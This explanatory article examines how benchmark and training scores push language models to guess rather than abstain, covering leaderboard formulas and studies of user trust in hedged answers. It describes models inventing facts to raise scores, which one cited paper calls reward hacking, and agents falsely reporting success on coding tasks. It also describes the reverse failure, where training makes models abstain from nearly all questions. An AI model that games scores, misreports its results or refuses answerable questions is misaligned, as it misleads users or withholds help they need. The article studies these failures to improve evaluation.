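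The proof and the experiment establish what a score rewards, but there is less evidence about how far developers go to raise their scores. Kalai and colleagues write that developers in effect optimize scores throughout development, including when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. They note in support that Google and OpenAI publish results on many of the tests in the survey. Publishing a score shows that a company cares about it, but not how much reliability the company would give up to raise it.

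Some of the paper's own evidence counts against this argument. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than its predecessor, and Anthropic released a model that declined to answer a third of the questions. Both companies accepted a lower accuracy score in return for fewer errors. The *Nature* article also takes its example of a penalty of 1, the "net score", from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, so at least one developer already uses a score that penalizes errors.

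SimpleQA suggests that how companies report results matters as much as how a test is designed. *Measuring short-form factuality* (2024), the paper that introduced it, puts questions a model doesn't attempt in a separate category. It describes the ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as possible and doesn't attempt those it isn't confident about. Companies can still publish the accuracy figure by itself, and Kalai and colleagues cite Google's Gemini 3 announcement as an example.

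Training experiments give a better idea of what would happen if a developer pursued accuracy alone. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *TruthRL* (2025) compared a reward that scores errors and abstentions the same with one that scores abstentions above errors but below right answers. The first quickly drove abstention to nearly zero, while the second preserved a meaningful amount. *KARL* (2026) likewise found that a right-or-wrong reward improved accuracy but eliminated abstention. Training directly on this kind of score can therefore produce a model that always guesses, but neither experiment measures the weaker pressure of choosing between finished models by their test scores.

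Changing the reward can also reverse the habit of guessing. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model that rarely abstained, with a reward of 1 for either a right answer or an explicit statement of uncertainty. Afterward the model abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of facts about both famous and obscure subjects, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Those figures imply about 18 right answers and 27 wrong ones per 100 questions, compared with about 22 right and 78 wrong before training if the model had attempted every question.

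### The risk of training a model to abstain from everything

Changing how tests are scored may be as simple as OpenAI's post suggested, but developers who also penalize errors in training can end up with a model that declines to answer too readily. *KARL* explains how this happens under a common method in which the model attempts each question several times and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average.

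Suppose a model in training makes eight attempts at a hard question, where a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and an error −1. Six attempts are wrong and two are abstentions, so the average score is −0.75. The abstentions score above the average, so training makes them more likely. Eventually all eight attempts are abstentions. None scores above the average, so the model learns nothing more from the question, even if it could have found the answer with more practice. If this happens on enough questions, the model abstains from nearly everything.

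*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) develops a mathematical theory of this collapse and presents it as a "dynamical caveat" to the program of Kalai and colleagues. The fix it proposes resembles an existing method that rewards right answers and scores the model's reported confidence. The collapse isn't inevitable, since models trained with the three-level reward in *TruthRL* kept the ability to answer. But a scoring rule that correctly ranks two finished models may be a poor reward for training one.

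### Whether models can act on a stated penalty

An incentive changes a model's behavior only if the model can respond to it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that its scoring rule rewards answering when the chance of being right is above a stated threshold, but can't ensure that the model knows that chance. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) raises a related problem with the preprint's explanation. A model may invent a fact because it has learned that guessing is rewarded, or because it can't retrieve the real one. Kalai and colleagues name both causes, but their analysis doesn't separate them empirically.

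*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 frontier models with prompts that included a penalty of 100 points for a wrong answer and a reward of 1 point for a right one. Under that rule, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, reviews several experiments with stated thresholds or penalties and concludes that these had only a partial effect, or none, on how often models abstained. In one experiment, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even though its instructions set a threshold of 10%.

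Moon also ran the most detailed test of the open-rubric idea so far, on 12 versions of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts used the *Nature* article's wording. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on an average of 20% of questions. Moon then added one line, "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", and the average rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have produced many more abstentions, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. The abstention rate therefore depended on the mention of abstaining and hardly at all on the threshold.

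The models sometimes declined a question when the threshold was 50% but answered it when the threshold was 90%, which no consistent belief would justify. Without the added line, a given model made contradictory decisions like this on up to 40% of its questions.

Poor self-knowledge can't be the whole explanation. In another test, Moon showed the models a candidate answer, told them its exact probability of being right, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The models only had to compare that probability with a threshold, but they averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

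These models are much smaller than the four in the *Nature* experiment, which did abstain more as the threshold rose, so the problem may lessen with scale. The results still affect how to interpret open-rubric scores. A model that abstains more often after seeing a rubric may be responding only to the permission to abstain. A score below zero means that a model answered too often, but it doesn't show whether the model misjudged its chances of being right or failed to apply the rule. Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions change with the threshold, and which questions it answers.

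Open rubrics can still be a good test when models fail them, but these failures weaken the hope that models will become reliable soon after the scoring changes. Moon trained one 7-billion-parameter model on examples with stated thresholds, and it didn't consistently follow thresholds it hadn't seen in training.

### The objection that hallucination is built in

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, only continues patterns in text, has no contact with the world, and can't detect when a pattern no longer matches the facts. It must always produce some continuation, so it doesn't choose guessing over silence. On this view, better benchmarks may change how often a model makes things up, but only an external system that checks its claims can stop it.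 Their checking system, the Licensing Oracle, compares each claim with a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain when the claim fails. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests.

In OpenAI's earlier post, Kalai and colleagues reject the general claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to produce "I don't know", but they consider this just another text pattern, produced without the knowledge needed to determine when to use it.

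The SimpleQA results are hard to reconcile with that last step. GPT-5-mini was right on about 43% of the questions it chose to answer and about 9% of those it attempted only when instructed to. Whatever is happening inside the model, its abstentions were a good indication of where it would be wrong. Ackermann and Emanuilov have a stronger case for doubting that the problem can be completely fixed. Even with the mitigation, GPT-5 answered about 14% of the questions incorrectly, and two matching answers can both be false. An external checker could catch some of these errors, but only where someone has compiled the relevant facts. Its success is also weak evidence about incentives, since a developer still needs a reason to install a checker that makes the product answer fewer questions.

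### What happens when nobody states the penalty

Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics are more realistic in one respect, because users rarely specify a confidence threshold. Someone who asks a chatbot for a birthday doesn't add that a wrong date would hurt them three times as much as a right one would help. A test made up entirely of open rubrics wouldn't detect a model that followed every rubric but guessed in ordinary conversation.

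The paper expresses the hope that models will learn, as people do, to guess freely on exams and be more careful in everyday life. To do this, a model must estimate the stakes from the question. Closed tests could measure this skill if the penalty varied with the harm an error would do, but their designers would then have to decide how harmful each error is. Stating the penalty in the question avoids that difficulty, but the test then no longer requires the model to estimate the stakes, which a chatbot has to do every day.

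The proposed scoring has no category for hedged answers either. The experiment sorts responses into right, wrong and unanswered, so a model that wrongly says "I think it's 15 June, but I'm not sure" scores the same as one that gives the wrong date confidently. Kalai and colleagues call these three categories deliberately simple and would like tests to handle phrases such as "I would guess". Until then, even a reformed benchmark would mainly reward models for choosing well between answering and abstaining, and would give developers little reason to work on the hedged answers that Yona and colleagues recommend.

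## Whether the rankings buyers read still reward guessing

The survey by Kalai and colleagues covered leaderboards mostly as they stood in June 2025. That November, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers, launched AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that deducts a point for each wrong answer. Developers and business buyers watch the company's rankings closely, according to VentureBeat. Since January 2026, the test has counted toward the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score.

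A model can now move up a widely read ranking by saying "I don't know". How much it gains depends on the ranking's formula, which gives strange results for the most knowledgeable models.

### How AA-Omniscience scores an answer

The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) explain in *AA-Omniscience* that an automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and discarded those that were too easy or ambiguous. They wanted questions that only an expert could answer, each with a single short answer. One answer, for example, is the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models have to answer from memory, without a search engine.

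The instructions tell the model to give just the answer or, if it doesn't know, to say so, because that is better than answering wrongly. Another model then grades the response. A correct answer earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1. An abstention earns 0, as does a partially correct answer, such as "25" when the exact figure is 24.8. The net score is the average multiplied by 100, so it runs from −100 to 100. The error penalty is therefore 1, and the confidence threshold is 50%.

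The grading instructions also cover answers that admit ignorance but suggest possibilities. In their example, a model is asked who first proposed a philosophical thought experiment about fake barns, and it replies that it doesn't know but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, yet the grader must mark the response "not attempted". A suggestion made this way doesn't change the grade, whether it is right or wrong, so the test gives developers no reason to make hedged answers more useful.

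### Results from November 2025 to the end of 2026

At launch, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, led by Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. A model that declined every question would have come fourth, though none did, and even the most cautious attempted 42% of the questions. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding such a model is a weakness and suggest that a later version could deduct half a point per error.

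The launch results also showed that the overall rankings at the time were a poor guide to factual reliability. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the Intelligence Index, which then gave no weight to hallucination, but poorly on AA-Omniscience. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that scored well below the frontier on most tests, was among the better performers on AA-Omniscience.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, with 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected faulty ones, and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, the highest on both measures.

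The table shows results per 100 questions. The last row is from version 1.1 and isn't directly comparable with the others. Some entries are calculated from the published figures, so they may be off by a point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 26% | −6 | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 48% | 5 | 46% |
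| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 81% | −10 | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57 | 37 | 86% | 20 | 39% |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 63 | 19 | 51% | 43 | 23% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 50 | 8 | 15% | 42 | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max), v1.1 | 79 | 12 | 57% | 67 | 13% |

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, shows why accuracy alone is a poor guide. Artificial Analysis ranked it first for accuracy that spring, but when it didn't get a question right, it nearly always gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

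Google's models changed the most. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro took first place soon after the test's launch with a score of 13, mainly because it was 14 points more accurate than xAI's Grok 4, the previous leader on accuracy. Those figures imply about 53 right answers and 40 wrong ones per 100 questions. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was about as accurate and had a hallucination rate 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Gemini 4 Argon then reduced the rate to 15% but was 5 points less accurate.

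This is consistent with Google responding to the new scoring, although Google may have had other reasons to reduce guessing. It does show that a developer can make a leading model much more willing to abstain without losing much accuracy.

### What the hallucination rate leaves out

About 13% of Fable 5.2's answers were false, but its hallucination rate was 57% because that rate leaves out every question the model got right. It measures how often the model gave a wrong answer on the rest.

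The calculation for Fable 5.2 takes three steps:

1. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. With 79% right and a net score of 67, the model gave wrong answers to about 12% of all the questions.
2. It failed to get 21% of the questions right. These are the 12% it got wrong and another 9% on which it abstained or gave a partially correct answer.
3. The hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57%.

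The rate therefore estimates how likely a model is to give a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. A buyer probably cares more about how likely a given answer is to be wrong, and the two probabilities can differ widely. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate at launch because it usually declined to answer when it lacked the right answer. But it had the right answer so rarely that 58% of the answers it gave were wrong. Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.2 have very different hallucination rates, yet about 13% of the answers each gave were wrong, though on different sets of questions.

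Very small models can also do well on this measure. In mid-2026 Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, with the lowest rate of any model, at 1%. A model that small can answer few of the questions correctly, so it must have declined nearly all of them.

The denominator can also make the most knowledgeable models look worse than they are. Suppose 2 of every 100 reference answers on the test are wrong, and a model loses points for contradicting them. Those 2 questions would be about a tenth of Fable 5.2's 21 failures but only about a thirtieth of Claude 4.1 Opus's 64. As models approach perfect accuracy, the rate increasingly depends on a few unusually hard or faulty questions.

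On version 1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon (at its medium reasoning setting) and Gemini 4 Argon both have hallucination rates of about 4%, so each gave at most about 4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with Fable 5.2's 12. They also answered fewer questions correctly. Argon's accuracy on the original test was 50%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). On version 1.1, settings of Fable 5.2 have the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64. A model with a 4% hallucination rate would need an accuracy of about 65% to score 64, so neither Gemini model can have been much more accurate than that. Fable 5.2 answered at least 13 more questions per 100 correctly than either of them.

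Which model is better depends on how much errors matter to the buyer. On the original test, GPT-6 Astra leads Argon by 63 to 50 when errors carry no penalty. With a penalty of 1, they are practically tied at 43 and 42, and with a penalty of 3, Argon leads by about 26 to about 6. A buyer who wants ideas to check could reasonably choose Astra, while one who needs figures to print could reasonably choose Argon.

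News coverage can blur these distinctions. The headline of *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) calls Carbon "the least likely to hallucinate", but *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it had a higher hallucination rate than Argon. The reasoning setting may explain the difference, since Artificial Analysis used the high setting in its launch results, while the 4% figure is for the medium setting.

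### How the Intelligence Index values a guess

The Intelligence Index uses accuracy and the hallucination rate from AA-Omniscience as separate components, rather than the net score. In version 5.0.1, from November 2026, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. These weights have been the same since September, up from 8% and 4% in June.

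Write c for accuracy and h for the hallucination rate, both as fractions. AA-Omniscience then contributes

10c + 5(1 − h)

points to an Index score out of 100. To find out when guessing pays, suppose the model turns one abstention into an answer, and call the number of questions N.

1. If the answer is right, c rises by 1/N. The number of wrong answers stays the same, but there are now fewer questions that the model didn't get right, so h rises too, by about h/(N(1 − c)). The contribution changes by [10 − 5h/(1 − c)]/N.
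2. If the answer is wrong, c stays the same and h rises by 1/(N(1 − c)). The contribution falls by [5/(1 − c)]/N.
3. With a chance p of being right, the guess raises the expected contribution when p[10 − 5h/(1 − c)] > (1 − p) × 5/(1 − c).
4. Multiplying both sides by (1 − c)/5 gives p[2(1 − c) − h] > 1 − p. Collecting the terms in p then gives

p > 1/(2(1 − c) + 1 − h).

If a model's accuracy and hallucination rate are both 50%, the right-hand side is 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 67%. The model should abstain unless its confidence is at least two-thirds, a higher threshold than the net score's 50%.

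The threshold differs by model. The table applies the current weights to the results above, most of which come from the original test.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Chance of being right needed for a guess to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 41% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 15% | 54% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 71% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 51% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 100% |
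| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 57% | 118% |

Another guess would lower Fable 5.2's contribution to the Index even if the guess were certain to be right. Suppose that out of every 100 questions it got 79 right, got 12 wrong and abstained on 9. If it then answered those nine correctly too, its net score would rise from 67 to 76. But its hallucination rate would jump from 57% to 100%, because every question it didn't get right would now be a wrong answer rather than an abstention. Its contribution to the Index would fall from about 10.0 points to 8.8, although it answered more questions correctly and made no more errors.

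This happens whenever h is greater than 2(1 − c), which becomes more likely as accuracy rises. Rounding in the published figures doesn't change the conclusion for Fable 5.2. Correcting one of its wrong answers would still raise its score, so the formula doesn't discourage all learning. Using the net score in the Index would remove the problem.

A fall of 20 percentage points in the hallucination rate adds 1 point to a model's Index score. Carbon led the Index with 59 when Google announced it in October 2026, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 and GPT-6 Astra with 57. A lower hallucination rate can therefore decide which company comes first, but it can't make a weak model a leader. Artificial Analysis credited Argon's strong result partly to fewer hallucinations, but under the Index's weighting, the lower rate accounts for less than 2 of the 23 points separating Argon from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

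### The other 85% of the Index

Declining to answer earns points in only one of the Index's nine tests.

| Test | Weight | What it asks of the model | Credit for declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | Recall facts | Yes, through the hallucination rate |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | Answer expert-level academic questions | None |
| CritPt v2 | 10% | Solve research-level physics problems | None |
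| GDP.pdf | 5% | Answer questions about long documents | None |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | Produce reports, spreadsheets and other business files | None described |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Carry out office tasks across several apps | None |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Make changes to real software projects | None |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Complete technical tasks on a computer | None |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Carry out scientific workflows | None |

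HLE-Diamond is the clearest case of a test that still rewards guessing. It is a revised set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, half testing knowledge and half reasoning. Under its instructions, a model gives an explanation, an answer, and a confidence score from 0% to 100%. The grader records the confidence, but the Index counts only whether the answer is right. A wrong answer given with 5% confidence therefore scores the same as one given with 100% confidence, and the same as no answer.

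The Index thus encourages guessing on one set of factual questions and discourages it on another. To compare these incentives, suppose a model with an accuracy and hallucination rate of 50% on AA-Omniscience faces one doubtful question on each test. On HLE-Diamond, a right answer adds 0.01 Index points (10 points divided by 1,000 questions), and a wrong one subtracts nothing. On AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 questions, a right answer adds about 0.0017 points and a wrong one subtracts about 0.0033. If the model guesses on both, with the same chance of being right each time, it gains points on average when that chance is above 22%, compared with 67% if it guesses only on AA-Omniscience.

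A model can do better by guessing on HLE-Diamond and abstaining on AA-Omniscience. It can do this because only the AA-Omniscience instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. A high position in the Index therefore doesn't show how a model behaves when a user asks a factual question without such an instruction.

### Why coding and agent tasks may be different

Most of the remaining tests ask the model to complete a task rather than recall a fact. Many of them test agents, models that work in many steps using software tools. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) argues that a model should never make up facts, but that attempts that might fail are useful in other work, such as coding a new feature.

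Differences in how long answers take to check support this distinction. If a programmer can run tests in a minute, code with a 30% chance of working may well be worth having. Deducting a point for each failure would discourage attempts that take the user almost no effort to check. An invented legal citation can take much longer to check, and a reader who doesn't suspect it may not check it at all.

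The argument is weaker when users can't easily tell whether the work succeeded. Terminal-Bench 4.0 grades each task with hidden tests, which a customer with a similar task wouldn't have. FrontierCode 2.0 measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept a change, which in practice they would have to spend time reviewing. On both benchmarks, an agent that says it failed scores no better than one that wrongly reports success, even though the false report could do far more damage. A test could give partial credit for accurately reporting failure without penalizing the attempt.

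AutomationBench-AA does penalize some harmful attempts. An agent earns the share of a task's objectives that it completes, but scores zero on the task if it breaks a rule. Suppose it has completed four of five equal objectives, and the last step will either succeed or break a rule. Stopping earns 0.8, while continuing earns 1 if the step succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, so continuing raises the agent's expected score only if the chance of success is above 80%. But an agent that has completed no objectives can't lower its score by taking a risk. A legal test that Artificial Analysis runs outside the Index likewise gives no credit to work with a serious hallucination, so such an error scores the same as an abstention.

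AA-Briefcase lets agents abstain by using a command that abandons the task. Agents are told to use it only when a task is truly impossible, not "to escape difficulty". That may be sensible for a business report, since a manager can use an incomplete draft. But judges also compare the reports for depth of analysis and professional presentation, and neither criterion mentions whether a report makes its uncertainties clear.

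### The scores that developers advertise

Developers choose which results to show in launch announcements. Google's 2026 announcements emphasize the number of tests its models win. According to Franzen, Gemini 4 Carbon leads in 15 of the 17 rows in Google's table. In the other two, an OpenAI model leads on a software-engineering test and an Anthropic model leads on a computer-use test. The finding that Carbon hallucinated more than Argon came from independent testing.

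The table for Gemini 4 Argon was similar. The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an audit by a machine-run site, counts 19 rows, with Argon leading on 13, tied on one and trailing on five. The audit also mentions that Google's launch materials included a claim about hedging. The site tested that claim with only 20 prompts and did not rank models.

A table that ranks models by test scores favors guessing wherever the tests score only accuracy, because a model can win by a fraction of a point no matter how many errors it makes. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, however, included a net score, which accounts for errors.

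Independent testers can make up for some of this selectivity. Artificial Analysis gave Argon's low hallucination rate its own heading in its launch review, and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), also from Artificial Analysis, lists AA-Omniscience among the four tests on which Carbon came first. Martindale's headline suggests that journalists consider a low hallucination rate newsworthy too. A developer that reduces guessing can get good publicity for it, but neither the reviews nor the headline shows that this wins customers.

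### How close the tests have come to open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues wanted the most influential tests to give models the exact penalty for a wrong answer. Of the nine tests in the Index, AA-Omniscience comes closest. Its original instructions rank admitting ignorance above a wrong answer but don't specify the penalty. The size of the penalty matters because a model that is 40% sure of an answer should abstain if the penalty is 1 but answer if it is 0.5. Artificial Analysis' descriptions of the other eight tests don't mention a stated penalty for wrong answers.

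The missing number may make little difference for now. In Moon's experiments, small models abstained far more often when the prompt mentioned abstaining, but the size of the penalty barely affected them. If larger models behave similarly, the wording in AA-Omniscience already has most of the effect a full open rubric would have.

Stating the penalty would be simple for the net score, which subtracts 1 point for every error. It would be much harder for the Index, where the effect of an error depends on how the model does on all the other questions. When accuracy and the hallucination rate are both 50%, the 67% threshold is equivalent to a penalty of 2 points. For GPT-6 Astra the equivalent is more than 4, and for Fable 5.2 no penalty, however large, matches the formula. Artificial Analysis would have to replace the two separate components with a fixed penalty to be able to tell every model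 the same rule.

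## How users respond when an AI states its uncertainty

Users often can't tell whether an AI's answer is right, but they still have to decide how much to rely on it. Several research teams have studied this by showing people AI answers, some hedged and some not, without telling them which are correct. In most of these experiments, people rely less on hedged answers. That helps them if the hedged answers are mostly wrong, but can hurt them if many are right.

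### The effect of "I'm not sure, but..."

*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early and much-cited experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional search engine built on a language model. When the engine used a first-person hedge like the one in the title, people were less confident in it and agreed with its answers less often, but their own answers were more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that they improved by following fewer of the engine's wrong answers, though they still followed some.

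In the same study, impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had effects in the same direction, but they were weaker and not statistically significant. One possible reason is that a reader can take "it's not clear" to mean that nobody in medicine knows the answer, rather than that the system might be wrong.

Kim and colleagues reported that first-person hedges improved accuracy, but *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) cites their experiment as showing that hedging reduced acceptance without improving accuracy.

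The experiment also shows why a fall in trust is hard to interpret. The engine was sometimes wrong, and people who trusted it less made better decisions. Their lower trust might be the first step toward the loss of users that Xing predicts, but it would hurt a company selling the engine only if they also used it less or paid less for it.

Taking an AI's stated uncertainty into account doesn't always improve people's decisions. Poelitz and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which people saw a confidence score beside each AI recommendation. They accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions got no better. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, so those who rejected a low-confidence recommendation had to rely on their own judgment where it was also weak.

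### How confident a plain answer sounds

Most chatbot answers express neither doubt nor confidence, so users have to infer how reliable a plain statement is. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers and colleagues, compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence. Participants read the model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with its explanations, and judged how likely each answer was to be right.

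Participants who read the model's default explanations overestimated the accuracy of its answers, and they were worse than the model's internal confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. They did better on both counts when the wording of the explanations was changed to match the model's confidence. The model therefore had useful information about its own reliability that its usual wording didn't convey.

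Longer explanations also made participants more confident in an answer, even when the extra text didn't make it more likely to be right. A developer who removed words like "definitely" from a model's answers could therefore still raise users' confidence in them by making them longer.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) notes that people tend to rely on answers with no marker of certainty even more than on answers that begin with something like "It's definitely". If so, a model that leaves out its uncertainty, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave three wrong birthdays, can benefit from sounding confident without using emphatic wording.

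A friendly or conversational manner can have a similar effect. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports on an experiment by Maggie Liao of the University of Georgia and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State. The more conversational the chatbot was, the more users trusted it, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Sundar attributes this to replies seeming tailored to the user because they are written for that person's exact question. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) similarly found that a warm manner made people agree more with a chatbot's incorrect answers.

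Warmth and a conversational style can each make a false answer more believable, even though neither is a statement of confidence. They also make it harder to tell whether users reward confidence, because a person who prefers a smooth, detailed answer to a halting one may be responding to the quality of the writing. The length, fluency and friendliness of an answer may also weaken the effect of a hedge.

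### Confident wording and the search for errors

In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues tested whether an AI's tone affects how carefully people examine its reasoning. They recruited 800 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each person saw one picture, a description of a situation, and an AI's verdict on whether the behavior was morally acceptable, with step-by-step reasons. The researchers had planted errors in most of the explanations by removing a step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They then edited the tone, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in the hedged version, "likely" in the neutral one and "definitely" in the confident one.

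Participants first said whether the reasoning contained an error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

| Tone | Said there was an error | Agreement with the verdict | Trust in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

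In this experiment, the confident tone made people less likely to report an error, but the differences in agreement and trust were too small to be statistically significant. The reduced scrutiny helps a system whose reasoning is flawed.

The table's percentages for the three tones appear to cover sound explanations as well as flawed ones, so they don't measure only how often participants found real errors. Participants reported an error 58% of the time on average across the three kinds of flawed explanation, and about 48% of the time when explanations with no planted error are included. The three tones average 46%, which is closer to the second figure. Some of the extra error reports under a hedged tone may therefore have been false alarms.

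Trust was lower among people who noticed a problem. On flawed explanations, those who reported an error gave the system an average trust rating of 1.99, compared with 3.12 among those who didn't. The second figure is close to the 3.23 that participants gave for sound explanations. Park and colleagues didn't assign people to notice errors, so this comparison doesn't establish that noticing them lowered trust. People who already disliked the verdict may have looked harder for mistakes.

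The placement of the hedges may explain why these results differ from those of the medical experiment, where confidence fell. A "perhaps" in the middle of an argument is easier to take as ordinary style than "I'm not sure, but..." at the start of an answer, which is a direct warning about the whole answer. Moral questions are also unusual because people have their own views about the verdict, and in this experiment agreement and trust were strongly correlated (0.82).

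### What a hedge means to the person reading it

The same words can signal different amounts of doubt to different readers. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected 10,000 expressions of uncertainty that four AI models had written at five intended levels of confidence. Five crowd workers scored each expression from 0 to 100 for how confident it sounded. To remove unreliable scores, the team calculated the average score at each level among the workers who had followed instructions most consistently, then kept only scores within one standard deviation of that average.

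Only 12,762 of the 50,000 scores were usable, and only 1,622 of the 10,000 expressions had three or more usable scores. Carelessness explains part of this, since some workers gave 100 to a flat refusal to answer. But the result also suggests that a phrase a model generates to convey "low confidence" can convey a different level to readers. A percentage would be less ambiguous, although OpenAI's Model Spec makes conversational wording the default.

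Users' responses also depend on the language they are reading. Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 people fluent in English and French, 45 in English and German, and 45 in English and Japanese. Each participant saw 60 hard geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, half in each of their two languages. Below each question they saw only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", so they had only its wording to judge the reply by when they chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer.

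The team combined the reliance rates with results from a separate multiple-choice test of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. The last row of the table shows the product of the two rates, which estimates how often a user would rely on a wrong answer when the model sounds certain.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants relied on emphatic replies | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
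| GPT-4o's emphatic answers were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated reliance on wrong answers | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

The estimate assumes that people would rely on emphatic wording as often for the multiple-choice questions as for the geography ones. GPT-4o is also an old model, so the second row is a poor guide to current error rates. The differences in how people respond to wording are likely to last longer.

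Participants tested in both languages were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers routinely use phrases such as "I think", so a hedge is weaker evidence that the speaker is unsure. When GPT-4o was asked to include an expression of certainty or doubt, 59% of those it produced in Japanese were weak ones of this kind.

### Hedges on wrong answers and hedges on right ones

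In a study from September 2026, Poelitz and colleagues varied how accurately hedges flagged mistakes in a geography experiment. Participants couldn't tell whether a hedge was justified.

Their experiment used recordings of people and an AI solving a puzzle together. The person, called the Helper, could see a target pattern of four blocks. The AI, called the Worker, had 24 similar-looking pieces but couldn't see the pattern. The Helper described a piece, for example as a pink spiral, and the Worker chose one, placed it and reported back. The Helper couldn't see the Worker's board, so they had to judge from its message whether the Worker had understood. In the rounds the team used, the Worker chose the right piece only 36% of the time.

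The team then asked 210 adults in the United Kingdom to take the Helper's place. For each placement, participants estimated how likely it was to be right and how confident the Worker sounded. They also chose whether to accept the placement, undo it, ask the Worker to explain, or give a more specific instruction. Each participant saw one of five versions of the recordings.

| Version | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements | How confident the Worker sounded (0–100) |
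|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 85.5 |
| Message plus an exact description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 85.7 |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong placements | 73.7% | 36.4% | 58.5 |
| Description, with hedges chosen by the AI's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 56.6 |
| Original message, with the board visible | 64.8% | 30.1% | 83.3 |

With the original messages, participants accepted wrong placements as readily as right ones. The Worker had often just repeated the Helper's vague description, so the Helper had nothing to check. An exact description reduced acceptance of wrong placements by 21 percentage points, even though it expressed no doubt, because participants could compare the piece with the one they wanted. Detail that a user can check may therefore be as useful as a hedge.

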